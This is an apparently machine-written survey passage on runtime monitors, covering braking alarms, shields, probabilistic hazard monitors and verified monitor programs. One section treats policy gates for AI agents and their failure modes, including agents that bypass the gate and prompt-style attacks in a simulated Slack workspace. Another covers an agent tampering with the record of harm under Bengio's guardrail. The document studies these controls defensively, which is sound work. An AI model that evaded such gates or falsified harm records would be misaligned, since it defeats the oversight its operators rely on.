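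The check can fail in two ways. If the controller orders 0.8 litres per second when the limit is 0.5, the monitor can discard the order before it reaches the valve. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) calls such a violation recoverable, because the action has had no permanent physical effect. But if the controller orders 0.5 litres per second and two seconds later the tank holds 99.6 litres instead of the expected 99, the extra water is already there. The monitor can then only start an emergency action, which will work only if the tank has enough room left. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee safety in this case only if there is a known limit on how far reality departs from the model.

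A failed check means that the safety proof no longer applies, but there may be no hazard. If the tank held 98.4 litres instead of 99, the check would also fail, even though the tank would be further from overflowing than the model predicts. A designer who cares only about overflow can avoid this false alarm by changing the model to allow for leaks.

The designer derives the braking alarm by similar reasoning, but works backwards from the collision to compute every combination of speed and gap from which the car can no longer stop in time. The monitor has to raise the alarm before the car reaches any of them. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes take effect 0.5 seconds after the alarm and slow it by 5 metres per second squared. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before the brakes act and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while they do,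 so the alarm must come by the time the gap has shrunk to 50 metres. If readings arrive every tenth of a second, the car moves two metres between readings, so the monitor has to raise the alarm at the first reading below 52 metres.

Ignoring the gap between readings, suppose that the road is damp and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. Braking then takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres, so the alarm is needed 60 metres from the obstacle. The monitor still raises it at 50 metres, which is correct under its model, and the car hits the obstacle at 32 km/h. A ModelPlex check could expose the error, because the car would lose 0.4 metres per second in each tenth of a second instead of 0.5. But the check could do this only after braking had begun, when the car has no better emergency action left.

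The designer can protect against this by assuming a more slippery road. The table compares an alarm at 50 metres with one at 110 metres, the distance needed if the car slows at only 2 metres per second squared, as it might on snow.

| Braking the road allows (m/s²) | Gap at which the alarm is needed | Alarm at 50 m | Alarm at 110 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 35 m | 0.75 s early | 3.75 s early |
| 5 | 50 m | On time | 3 s early |
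| 4 | 60 m | Late, impact at 32 km/h | 2.5 s early |
| 2 | 110 m | Late, impact at 56 km/h | On time |

A conservative model of this kind replaces an unknown quantity with the worst value in its range. Like any overestimate of the hazardous states, it eliminates missed alarms but causes false ones. On a dry road, the driver would get the 110-metre alarm nearly four seconds before needing to brake, at every queue of traffic and every red light where a car was waiting.

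Other researchers have applied these methods to real vehicles and robots. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the same logic to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for how self-driving cars should keep their distance. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the proofs from the model to the executable program on a small robot. In many such vehicles, a neural network estimates the gap from camera images. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, the validity of a generated monitor depends on whether the images are converted to distances correctly, because a proof that assumes a 50-metre gap does not guarantee safety if the gap is actually 40 metres.

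### "Perfect" detectors in fail-safe programs

Jhumka, Suri and Hiller, in *A Framework for the Design and Validation of Efficient Fail-Safe Fault-Tolerant Programs*, generate monitors that they call "perfect" detectors. A perfect detector is complete, meaning that it catches every error that would violate the program's safety specification, and accurate, meaning that it flags nothing else. The researchers start with a program that is safe unless a fault corrupts its memory, and add detectors that halt the program before it does anything unsafe.

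The method works backwards from the output. In one example, a program sends a value *z* to an actuator, and *z* must lie between 10 and 50. The program computes *z* as *x* + *y*, so just before that step the detector checks that *x* + *y* is between 10 and 50. If a fault has left *x* at 15 and *y* at 60, the sum is 75 and the program halts. One step earlier, the program copies *y* from another variable *w*, so the detector there checks *w* + *x* against the same range. Repeating this process back to the sensor inputs catches errors sooner. *On Systematic Design of Fast and Perfect Detectors*, an earlier report on the same theory, proves that the transformation achieves the shortest possible detection delay.

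Branches make the early checks less exact. The example program reaches a branch where it will either add 5 to *w* or subtract 15 from it, depending on *x*. The check before the branch accepts any sum that would be fine on at least one path, which means any sum from 5 to 65. A sum of 60 passes even if the program is about to add 5, and the detector on that path has to stop it one step later. The claim of perfection is therefore better supported for the whole set of detectors than for each detector alone.

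The claim depends on several assumptions. The original program must already satisfy its specification when there are no faults, so the detectors protect against corrupted values but not against a misunderstood requirement. Faults must never corrupt the output variable directly, because a detector guards the program's steps and cannot stop an error that appears after the last one. The program must have finitely many states and produce each output after a bounded number of steps. Its current state must also contain any history the specification refers to. Halting must be safe, as it is for a railway signal but not for an aircraft's flight controls. The computation required is polynomial in the number of states, but that number can again be enormous.

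Jhumka and his co-authors tested the idea on software for an aircraft arrestor, the system that catches planes on short runways. They flipped bits in the two inputs of the module that controls the brake pressure. They compared the derived detector, which monitored both inputs, with two detectors taken directly from the specification, which monitored one input each. In one series of 3,840 errors injected into one input, 2,051 led to a violation of the safety specification. The specification-based detector for that input missed 490 of these and flagged 371 errors that led to no violation. Over both inputs, the derived detector scored 0.99975 on the researchers' measure of agreement with the safety specification, against 0.42 and 0.67 for the other two. They attribute its shortfall to errors that appeared after the plane had stopped, while the system was resetting.

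This is good evidence that the derived detector misses almost no violations of the specification, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because the measure is only the share of those violations that a detector catches. A detector that flagged every input as an error would score a perfect 1, and the authors don't report how many unnecessary alarms the derived one raised.

### Shields that correct the output

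A monitor that can only raise an alarm or halt the system is of little use where stopping is impossible. A shield sits between a controller and the outside world and replaces a forbidden output with a permitted one. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues explain the idea in *Shield Synthesis* with traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green for both roads at once. They must be red for both roads when an emergency vehicle approaches, and for at least one step before green passes from one road to the other.

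The shield needs only a few logic gates to enforce the first two rules. The highway gets green if the controller requests it and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets green under the same conditions, but only if the controller has not also requested green for the highway. If the controller requests green for both, the shield keeps the highway green and the farm road red. It passes every permitted output through unchanged.

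Enforcing the third rule requires memory. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller asks for green on both. The shield could correct this to green for the farm road alone or to red for both, but it cannot determine which the controller should have chosen, and the permitted next steps depend on the answer. Bloem and colleagues' shield therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs rule one out, and registers a second violation only if an output is inconsistent with both.

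The algorithm generates the shield by solving a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, the shield chooses the outputs, and the shield loses if an output ever breaks a rule. It finds the states from which the shield can always avoid losing, finds a strategy for doing so, and turns that strategy into a circuit. The circuit's outputs obey the rules whatever the controller does, so nobody has to verify the controller against those rules. Bloem and colleagues also require the shield to interfere as little as possible. After a violation, it may depart from the controller's outputs for at most *k* consecutive steps. If the controller breaks a rule again during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its corrections small.

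*Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) describes two requirements for such enforcers, which correspond to the two kinds of alarm failure. A sound enforcer always upholds the property, and a transparent one does not interfere with a system that is already behaving well. Cassar generates enforcers from a class of logical formulas and proves that they meet both requirements, but stresses that some formulas describe properties no enforcer could uphold. *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues, 2014) describes how to prevent forbidden steps in systems built from software components. Charafeddine and colleagues find that enforcing safety properties requires only one step of lookahead.

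A shield controls only the outputs that pass through it. It can hold a traffic light at red but cannot stop a driver from running the light. A shield's wrong correction takes effect immediately, whereas a person can check a false alarm before acting on it.

### Rules for AI agents

Since 2025, researchers have built similar gates for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a booking system or a bank account. The gate checks each tool call before it takes effect. The rules for these agents usually exist only as prose, such as "confirm with the customer before changing a booking", so several projects use a language model to translate them into a form that a program can check.

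Rules drafted by language models are useful but unreliable. In tests on household robots, the model-written rules in *AgentSpec* (2025) had 95.56 per cent precision and 70.96 per cent recall. If those terms have their usual meanings, nearly every alarm was right, but the rules missed almost three in ten dangerous cases. In five of eight driving scenarios, the rules prevented the car from breaking the law. *AIR* (2026) tested uncorrected rules from OpenAI's GPT-5 and found them effective overall, though some fitted only the examples in the prompt and others were too abstract to apply. It concludes that people still need to check the rules.

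In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model with 26 billion parameters translate the customer-service policies of a simulated airline and a simulated retailer, five times each. The model had to choose its conditions from a fixed list that people had prepared. Structural defects would have made 36.7 per cent of the 79 airline drafts and 13.2 per cent of the 53 retail drafts malfunction. One retail draft turned "authenticate the user" into a ban on every tool until the user was authenticated. The ban included the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no customer could have been authenticated.

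A simple program can catch such defects by comparing each draft with the list of tools and the inputs each accepts. Ten airline rules and five retail rules remained after repairs, the removal of duplicates, and a vote among the five attempts. The checks were still needed with a stronger model, because one of its rules would have blocked every call to all 14 airline tools. The checks can miss conflicts between rules because they examine each rule separately. Yu and colleagues constructed two rules that pass individually but block each other forever.

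Structural checks cannot establish whether a rule has the intended meaning. For a telephone company, the policy "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule against sending a request while a bill was overdue, although that is the only time a request should be sent. Yu and colleagues caught this error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

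With the final rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent, and for the retailer it fell from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate, hand-written checker. When they audited the checker, they found that it lacked two clauses of the retailer's policy. The gate lacked the same two, and a test can easily miss a monitor's errors if both omit the same rules. Adding the clauses to the checker raised the retailer's measured rate with the gate from 3.3 to 6.9 per cent.

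The policies were also ambiguous. Yu and colleagues asked a second language model to judge 159 of the calls, and it agreed with their checker on barely half. Transcripts showed that the judge was plainly wrong in 30 of the 77 disagreements, but another 43 depended on how to read the policy, for example on whether one "yes" from a customer covers several announced changes. If one "yes" is enough, the airline agent's violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3 to 36.8 per cent. Until someone settles such questions, there is no single written property against which a monitor could be perfect.

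Rules for agents involve the same trade-off as the braking alarm. In a simulated Slack workspace, one generated rule checked for information that the tools never supplied, so it never blocked anything. Yu and colleagues replaced it with a broader rule against writing to any target that the user had not named. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites another study in which generic rules about the order of an agent's actions raised alarms on 29.3 per cent of harmless runs.

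A monitor with a correct rule also needs the right observations. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) applies the argument from indistinguishable runs to AI agents. In one experiment, an agent needed approval for each incident before sending a report about it. With full observations, the monitors blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the label that tied each event to its incident, the monitors accepted approval for one incident as approval for a report about another. When he ​removed the approval events instead, they blocked both safe reports.

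The trap state arises again in Ferrando's work. If a monitor counts a blocked request as a violation, it stays in its alarm state and refuses every later request, even harmless ones. His gate therefore checks only whether the current request is allowed, given the actions carried out so far. He proves that such a gate prevents every unsafe effect if every action has to pass through it, actions go through one at a time, the gate rejects every unsafe action, and a rejection actually stops the action. An agent that can reach a tool without going through the gate breaks the first condition, however good the rules are.

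## Calculating risk when the hazard is hidden

If a hazard is not diagnosable, no monitor can always determine whether it is present, but a monitor may still be able to calculate how likely it is. Engineers then choose a threshold, and the monitor raises the alarm when the probability of the hazard, given the trace so far, exceeds it. The monitored property changes from "the car has left the road" to "the chance that the car has left the road is above 25 per cent". A monitor can check this new property without error and still often be wrong about whether the car has left the road.

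### A car on an icy road

The calculation needs a model of how the system changes state and what readings each state produces, usually a hidden Markov model. In this model, the system is always in one of finitely many states, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current one. The monitor receives only the readings, and different states can produce the same reading.

As a toy example, van der Maas and Junges (2025), in *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models*, model a car that is on a dry stretch of road, on an icy stretch, or off the road. The sensor reads "dry" on a dry stretch and "icy" in both other cases. The car moves between the three states with these probabilities:

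| State now | Next: dry | Next: icy | Next: off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |
| Icy | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Off the road | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose 40 cars start on a dry stretch and behave exactly in these proportions. After one step, 36 are on ice and 4 are off the road, and all 40 sensors read "icy". After the next step, 18 of the 36 have reached a dry stretch, 9 are still on ice and 9 have slid off. The 9 on ice, the 9 that just slid off and the 4 that left the road earlier make 22 cars with the trace dry, icy, icy, and 13 of them are off the road. The risk after that trace is 13/22, or 59 per cent.

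A computer gets the same answer by filtering. At each step it redistributes the probability among the states according to the table, sets the probability to zero for every state that would have given a different reading, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

With a threshold of 0.25, the monitor must not raise the alarm after the readings "dry, icy", where the risk is 1/10, but must raise it after "dry, icy, icy". In this model, it is enough to raise the alarm at the second "icy" in a row, because a "dry" reading proves that the car is on the road, so the count starts again, and each further "icy" increases the risk.

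This monitor is correct, but 9 of the 22 cars that set it off are still on the road. It also gave no alarm one step earlier, when 4 of the 40 cars had already left the road, so the alarm for those 4 comes a step late. Van der Maas and Junges count neither as an error, because they define missed and false alarms relative to the calculated risk. A different program could not tell these 22 cars apart, since they all have the same trace. Giving no alarm would be wrong for 13 of them instead of 9.

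The threshold depends on how much worse a missed alarm is than a false one. If a missed alarm is three times as bad, raising the alarm is the better choice whenever the risk is above 1/4. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/21, and the monitor has to raise the alarm at the first "icy", when 36 of the 40 cars are still on the road.

### Generating the monitor and checking it

A monitor could do the filtering while the car drives, but the on-board computer may not be powerful enough for a realistic model, and engineers would have to validate the filtering software. Van der Maas and Junges instead generate a finite automaton, like the one that monitored the gas burner, so the monitor never has to calculate a probability. They use two risk thresholds. The automaton must raise the alarm when the risk is above the upper threshold and stay silent when it is below the lower one.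 Either verdict is correct in between.

Their method combines a learning algorithm called L\* with a verifier. The learner selects traces, and a program calculates the risk of each one to determine whether it should raise the alarm. Once the results are consistent with some automaton, the learner proposes it as the monitor. The verifier then searches for a trace on which the proposed monitor is wrong. If it finds one, the learner uses that trace to improve its proposal, and the loop repeats until the verifier has shown that no such trace exists. Before each full search, the program tries up to 200 random traces, because early proposals contain many errors that take little computation to find.

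The verifier has to search for a trace by its risk, which is a conditional probability and so is awkward to optimise directly. Van der Maas and Junges avoid this by fixing a sequence of readings in advance and restarting the model whenever it produces a different reading. Every run that finishes then matches the chosen trace, and the share of these runs that end in a hazardous state is the trace's risk. A missed alarm is a sequence of readings on which the monitor raises no alarm but the risk is too high. An existing tool, PAYNT, can search for such a sequence without trying them one by one.

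Such a search can still take a very long time. Van der Maas and Junges prove that checking whether a monitor is correct, for traces up to a given length, is coNP-complete. A single misclassified trace is enough to show that a monitor is wrong, and checking that trace is quick. But unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a monitor is correct up to that length for every model and monitor.

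The proof turns a logic puzzle into a monitoring problem. The puzzle asks whether some choice of values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". Each run of the model has one hidden clause, chosen at random. The readings then give each variable a value, and the run ends in a hazardous state if those values satisfy the hidden clause. The risk of a trace is therefore the share of clauses that its values satisfy, and a trace with risk 1 exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The same construction shows that even closely approximating the highest possible risk is hard in general.

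The tool can handle some very large sets of traces. On a benchmark called Refuel, with 132 states and 72 possible readings, it took six seconds to prove that a 31-state monitor misses no alarm on any of about 10²² traces. Checking them individually at a billion traces a second would take about 300,000 years. Random testing was less reliable. When van der Maas and Junges replaced the verifier with up to 100,000 random traces, the learned monitor missed alarms in 6 of 38 benchmarks.

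However, the number of traces is a poor guide to how long a check takes. The check for missed alarms took 21 minutes for a model of an aircraft approaching a runway with a 394-state monitor, although there were only about 10¹³ traces. Checking an icy-road model with three states and two possible readings took less than a second for traces of up to 10 readings, but the check for false alarms took almost 21 minutes for traces of up to 25.

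Most of the benchmark proofs cover about ten readings, or one second of driving for a car that takes ten readings a second. The monitor can keep running after that, but the proof no longer applies, and van der Maas and Junges leave very long traces to future work. In the 40-car example, the fact that "dry" restarts the count answers the question for traces of every length, but a person had to notice it.

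### Where the probabilities come from

A proof over 10²² traces assumes that every probability in the model is correct. Suppose that in reality only 1 car in 100 leaves the road from a dry stretch and 1 in 20 from an icy one, while half of the cars on ice still reach a dry stretch at the next step. The risk after "dry, icy, icy" is then about 12 per cent instead of 59. The verified monitor still raises the alarm at the second "icy", but this is now a false alarm even by the monitor's own definition.

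Engineers usually estimate the probabilities from recorded or simulated runs, and rare events are the hardest to estimate. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. It compares the resulting monitors with an "ideal monitor", the one whose risk estimates have the smallest mean squared error of any monitor with the same readings. For a known hidden Markov model, the ideal monitor is the one that filters with the true probabilities. It still has no access to the hidden state, so in the icy-road example it reports a risk of 59 per cent for all 22 cars, including the 9 still on the road.

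A cautious monitor never reports a lower risk than the ideal one. Skurka and colleagues build one by calculating the highest risk that any model within the ranges would give. Suppose a car on ice has between a 1/10 and a 1/4 chance of sliding off, with the figure for "icy" adjusted to compensate and the other figures in the table unchanged. The risk after dry, icy, icy is then between 35 and 59 per cent, so the cautious monitor reports 59 per cent. Skurka and colleagues prove that such a monitor is cautious whenever the true model lies within the ranges, and that it can calculate the risk in polynomial time.

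The ranges start at almost 0 to 1 and narrow as the program simulates more runs. After each round, the program compares the highest and lowest possible risk for a sample of traces, then simulates more runs near the traces where the two are far apart. With unlimited data, the ranges converge to the true probabilities if the model has the right states.

Even with convergence, a range may not contain the true probability when learning stops. Under the update rule that Skurka and colleagues use, a range narrows roughly in proportion to 1/*N* after *N* visits to a state, while the random error in an observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*. If the initial range is given the weight of ten visits and the program then processes 10,000 visits in one batch, the range is about 0.001 wide. The typical error in estimating a probability of 1/4 from that many visits is about 0.004, so the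 range will often miss the true value, and the proof of caution does not cover those cases.

The cautious monitors nevertheless did well in experiments. The benchmarks were simulated landings on a runway with ground traffic, one robot tracking another, and the board game snakes and ladders. In one robot benchmark, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability understated the risk on almost half of the traces, while the cautious monitor almost always overstated it. Skurka and colleagues also built a model in which some dangerous states are very unlikely to occur. The ordinary monitor had so few examples of those states that it rated some high-risk traces as low-risk. The cautious monitor had wide probability ranges for them, so it overstated the risk instead.

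Missing states were a greater problem than imprecise probabilities. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some of the system's variables from the learner, the cautious monitor underestimated some risks on snakes and ladders. Wider probability ranges cannot correct this, because they only cover models with the same states. For example, a road model without a state for standing water will misjudge the risk on a flooded road, whatever probabilities it allows.

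The methods also did poorly on large models. On a landing model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and the test on a model with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. The system in every test was a known Markov model, so the researchers could calculate the ideal answer. Nobody knows the true model of a real runway, so the tests provide little evidence of how the methods would perform on one.

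### Bounding the risk when the true theory is unknown

The ranges above assume that the engineers know the states. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from a list of complete theories about how the world works and assume only that one of them is true. To block dangerous actions by an AI agent, their system calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm before each action and rejects the action if that limit is too high. Despite its name, the Bayesian oracle can be wrong, because an action below the limit may still cause harm and the limit itself is only probably correct.

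Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule updates it as observations arrive. The result is called the theory's posterior probability. Suppose three theories remain and disagree about a proposed action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% |
| B | 8% | 5% |
| C | 2% | 60% |

The average prediction, weighted by each theory's posterior probability, is 2.5 per cent. If theory C is true, that is a disastrous underestimate. Using the most pessimistic theory on the list would be safe, but a long enough list will contain some theory that predicts disaster from any action.

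Bengio and colleagues set the limit on the risk using the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They rank the theories by posterior and keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction *α* of the combined posterior of itself and all the more likely theories. With *α* = 0.05, theory B stays because 8 is more than 5 per cent of 98, and C drops out because 2 is less than 5 per cent of 100, so the limit is 5 per cent. With *α* = 0.01, C stays as well and the limit rises to 60 per cent.

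Let *p* be the prior probability of the true theory and *δ* the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Their main theorem is that if *α* is less than *δp*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true theory is never dropped, and the true risk never exceeds the limit, at any time or for any action. This holds because observations produced by the true theory tend to support it. They may count against it for a while by chance, but the probability that its posterior ever falls below *δp* is at most *δ*.

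The theorem allows the observations to depend on one another and to change over time. For independent observations from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. They do not show how much data is enough, so an operator could not tell when to start relying on the result.

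The main theorem also requires the prior probability of the true theory, which nobody knows. If the theories are to describe the whole world, the list must be enormous and the prior of any one of them tiny. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) objects to priors over systems because engineers design systems rather than draw them at random from a known distribution. Its monitor assumes only that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, and it attaches a measure of confidence to its verdict. If that minimum is 1/100, a transition that has not happened in 1,000 visits to its starting state is almost certainly impossible. But this monitor has access to the system's states, and the assumption excludes the one-in-a-million failures that safety engineers worry about.

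Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrail on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The agent prefers arms that it expects to pay well, but the machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so the agent's goal conflicts with its safety. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all are equally likely at the start. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers simulated 10,000 games for each setting.

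When *α* was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. When *α* was close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. At high values, the guardrail also usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories.

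The theorem does not cover those high values of *α*. With 1,024 equally likely theories, 95 per cent confidence requires an *α* below about 1 in 20,000. In this experiment, the guardrail blocked almost everything at values that low, so the agent could not do useful work under a useful guarantee.

The experiment also shows how small risks add up. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often let the agent die when it allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent risk. An agent that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns has a 93 per cent chance of dying. Any monitor that applies a risk threshold to each decision has this problem, and the threshold has to fall as the number of decisions grows.

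Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that can tamper with the record of harm. As long as the recording works, the correct theory, which predicts harm, and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. With a small enough *α*, both are likely to remain on the list, and the guardrail can then block the first attempt at tampering if the correct theory counts tampering itself as harm.

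They list several other problems to solve before such a guardrail could work in practice. Nobody knows how to limit its overcaution, how to calculate the posteriors efficiently for realistic theories, or how to find the most pessimistic plausible theory quickly enough to vet each action. Harm would probably have to be specified in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. A neural network would have to estimate many of the quantities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI systems intended as guardrails of this kind.

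### Guarantees from samples

A less ambitious approach relies on examples instead of a model of the world. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023), Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues argue that guaranteeing zero failures is infeasible in practice for systems with machine-learned parts, because their surroundings are too uncertain. They propose to aim for statements of the form "with confidence 1 − *δ*, the error rate is at most *ε*", where the error rate is the rate under the conditions in which the system will operate.

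Bensalem and colleagues sketch a monitor that could support such a statement. It records a neural network's internal features on past inputs, groups similar cases and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts the network's decision on a new input if the input's features fall in a box of past successes, and rejects it if they fall in a box of past mistakes. Suppose the network was wrong on 20 of 1,000 cases in a box. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, then gives 95 per cent confidence that the network's true error rate in that box is at most 5.9 per cent. This requires that the cases are independent and that nobody used them to draw the box. The bound also covers only one box, and they leave it to future work to combine such bounds into a guarantee for the whole system.

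Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee using almost any danger score, however crude. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 hazardous situations and scored each one with a program. They set the alarm to sound at or above the fifth-lowest score. Suppose also that the recorded situations and the next hazardous one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have occurred is equally likely. The next situation's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The monitor misses the hazard only if its score is among the lowest five, so the chance of a missed alarm is 5 per cent (or less, if scores can tie).

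The method needs no assumption about how the score works, but no finite number of recorded hazards is enough to guarantee that the monitor never misses an alarm. Guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 in 1,000 takes at least 999 recorded hazards. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms. A monitor whose score is pure noise can meet a 95 per cent guarantee by raising the alarm in 95 per cent of all situations, dangerous or not. In experiments by Skurka and colleagues, a monitor based on conformal prediction was much less accurate than their own. They attribute this to its design, which assumes a system without random behaviour.

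The 5 per cent is an average over all hazardous situations, so it may not hold when conditions change. Suppose the monitor misses no hazards by day and half of them at night. If a tenth of the recorded hazards occurred at night, it misses the promised 5 per cent overall. If the operator then starts a night service and half of the hazards occur at night, the monitor misses 25 per cent of all hazards, even though its miss rates by day and by night have not changed. Engineers could correct for this shift by recalibrating, but only if they notice it and know that darkness is the cause.

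Many recordings from the same drive do not solve the problem, because a thousand camera frames of one near-collision are nearly identical and count as closer to one example than to a thousand. The monitor can also change the conditions it operates in. If its alarms make drivers slow down earlier, the remaining hazards may be the sudden ones, which it is worse at detecting.

The theorem of Bengio and colleagues still holds when conditions change, provided that one of its theories describes the change correctly. Any change in the monitored system can affect a conformal guarantee. If engineers calibrate a monitor on hazards that one controller caused and then replace that controller, they have to collect new examples, because the new controller may fail in different ways.

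## Machine-checked proofs that the monitor program is correct

A proof that the monitor program *M* agrees with the monitored property *φ* covers every trace the program could receive. It therefore still holds when the controller or the weather changes, whereas a guarantee from samples can lapse. But the proof shows only that *M* agrees with *φ*.

Methods for generating monitors come with correctness theorems, such as Leucker's for LTL formulas, but a programmer can still make mistakes when implementing a method. Researchers have therefore written proofs about the monitor programs themselves, mostly using software that checks every step.

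### What the proof has to establish

Francalanza and Seychell, in *Synthesising Correct Concurrent Runtime Monitors*, require a monitor that runs beside a system to flag only real violations (soundness) and to flag all of them (completeness). Engineers also need the monitor not to disturb the system it watches (non-interference).

The four-state monitor for the gas burner shows how to prove the first two. It has to raise the alarm exactly when the trace contains three unlit readings in a row. There are infinitely many traces, so nobody can check them one by one. The proof instead uses an invariant, a statement about the monitor's state and the trace so far that is true at the start and stays true after every reading. For the burner, the invariant has two parts:

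- In the alarm state, the trace contains three unlit readings in a row somewhere.
- In state 0, 1 or 2, the trace contains no such series and ends in exactly that many unlit readings.

Before the first reading, the trace is empty and the monitor is in state 0, so the invariant is true. Four states and two kinds of reading leave eight cases to check. Suppose the monitor is in state 2 and the next reading is unlit. By the invariant, the trace ended in two unlit readings, so it now ends in three, and the monitor correctly moves to the alarm state. If the next reading is of the other kind, the trace ends in no unlit readings, and the monitor correctly returns to state 0. The other six cases are just as short. By induction, the invariant holds after every trace, so the monitor is both sound and complete.

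The invariant has to be stronger than the theorem it proves. If the invariant were only that the alarm state means three unlit readings in a row, the proof would fail at state 2, because nothing would connect that state with the last two readings. For large monitors, finding a strong enough invariant is often the hard part.

A programming error makes one of the cases fail, so the proof cannot be completed. For example, the programmer might send the monitor from state 2 to state 1, instead of state 0, when the flame returns. After the readings unlit, unlit, lit, the monitor would be in state 1 although the trace ends in zero unlit readings. Two more unlit readings would then set off a false alarm.

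### Monitors with proofs

Many rules involve data as well as order. For example, each numbered request might need a reply with the same number one or two seconds later. *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Schneider, Basin and colleagues, describes VeriMon, a monitor for such rules that they built with the proof assistant Isabelle. VeriMon keeps a table for each part of the rule, listing the data values that make that part true. The invariant is that every table contains exactly the right values for the trace so far. Schneider and colleagues prove that the invariant holds at the start, that each step preserves it, and that the monitor's output therefore matches the definition of the logic.

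VeriMon's completeness is only eventual, so it may report a violation well after the violation becomes certain. Suppose requests 7 and 8 arrive at second 1, a reply to request 7 at second 2, and a reply to request 8 at second 5. The reply to request 8 is too late, and the violation is certain once second 3 has passed. But VeriMon updates its verdicts only when new data arrive, so it reports the violation at second 5, or at second 500 if nothing arrives before then. Like the monitor in Bollig's clock example, it needs a timeout to raise the alarm promptly.

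The proof took about 3,000 lines of Isabelle, from which Isabelle's code generator produced an OCaml program. VeriMon processed about 4,000 events per second on a test rule, while MonPoly, the unverified monitor on which it is modelled, processed 23,000. Much of that gap came from VeriMon's simpler algorithms. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues later verified faster ones in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. The new version, VeriMon+, took 2.5 seconds on a benchmark that took MonPoly 38. On another benchmark, VeriMon+ took 34 seconds, while Hydra, a specialised unverified monitor, took 0.3. The proof had by then grown to about 15,000 lines.

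Other tools check the specification before anyone turns it into a program. *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, by Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, extends the monitoring language Lola so that engineers can state their assumptions about the inputs and their expectations of the output. An SMT solver, a program that automatically decides logical and arithmetical conditions, then checks whether the expectations follow from the assumptions. For the burner, an engineer could assert that the alarm comes within five seconds of the flame going out. The solver would reject this assertion unless the engineer also assumed that readings arrive often enough. The rejection would reveal that the earlier rule failed to mention seconds.

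Such annotations helped Baumeister and colleagues find safety-critical errors in specifications for aircraft. Some were wrong default values, the values a monitor uses when a rule refers to an earlier reading and there isn't one yet. If the burner's rule treated missing readings as unlit, a single unlit reading at start-up would set off the alarm. Others were complicated mistakes in the algorithm that produced unexpected patterns over time.

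Copilot is a language for writing monitors of flight software, developed with NASA. *Assuring the Guardians* (Laurent, Goodloe and Pike, 2015) introduced a prover for Copilot specifications. In *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, Goodloe describes using it on a rule for keeping two aircraft at least five nautical miles apart. Among other properties, the prover showed that the rule gives the same answer from either aircraft's point of view. A specification can pass such checks and still be wrong, but they would probably catch a sign error in the formula.

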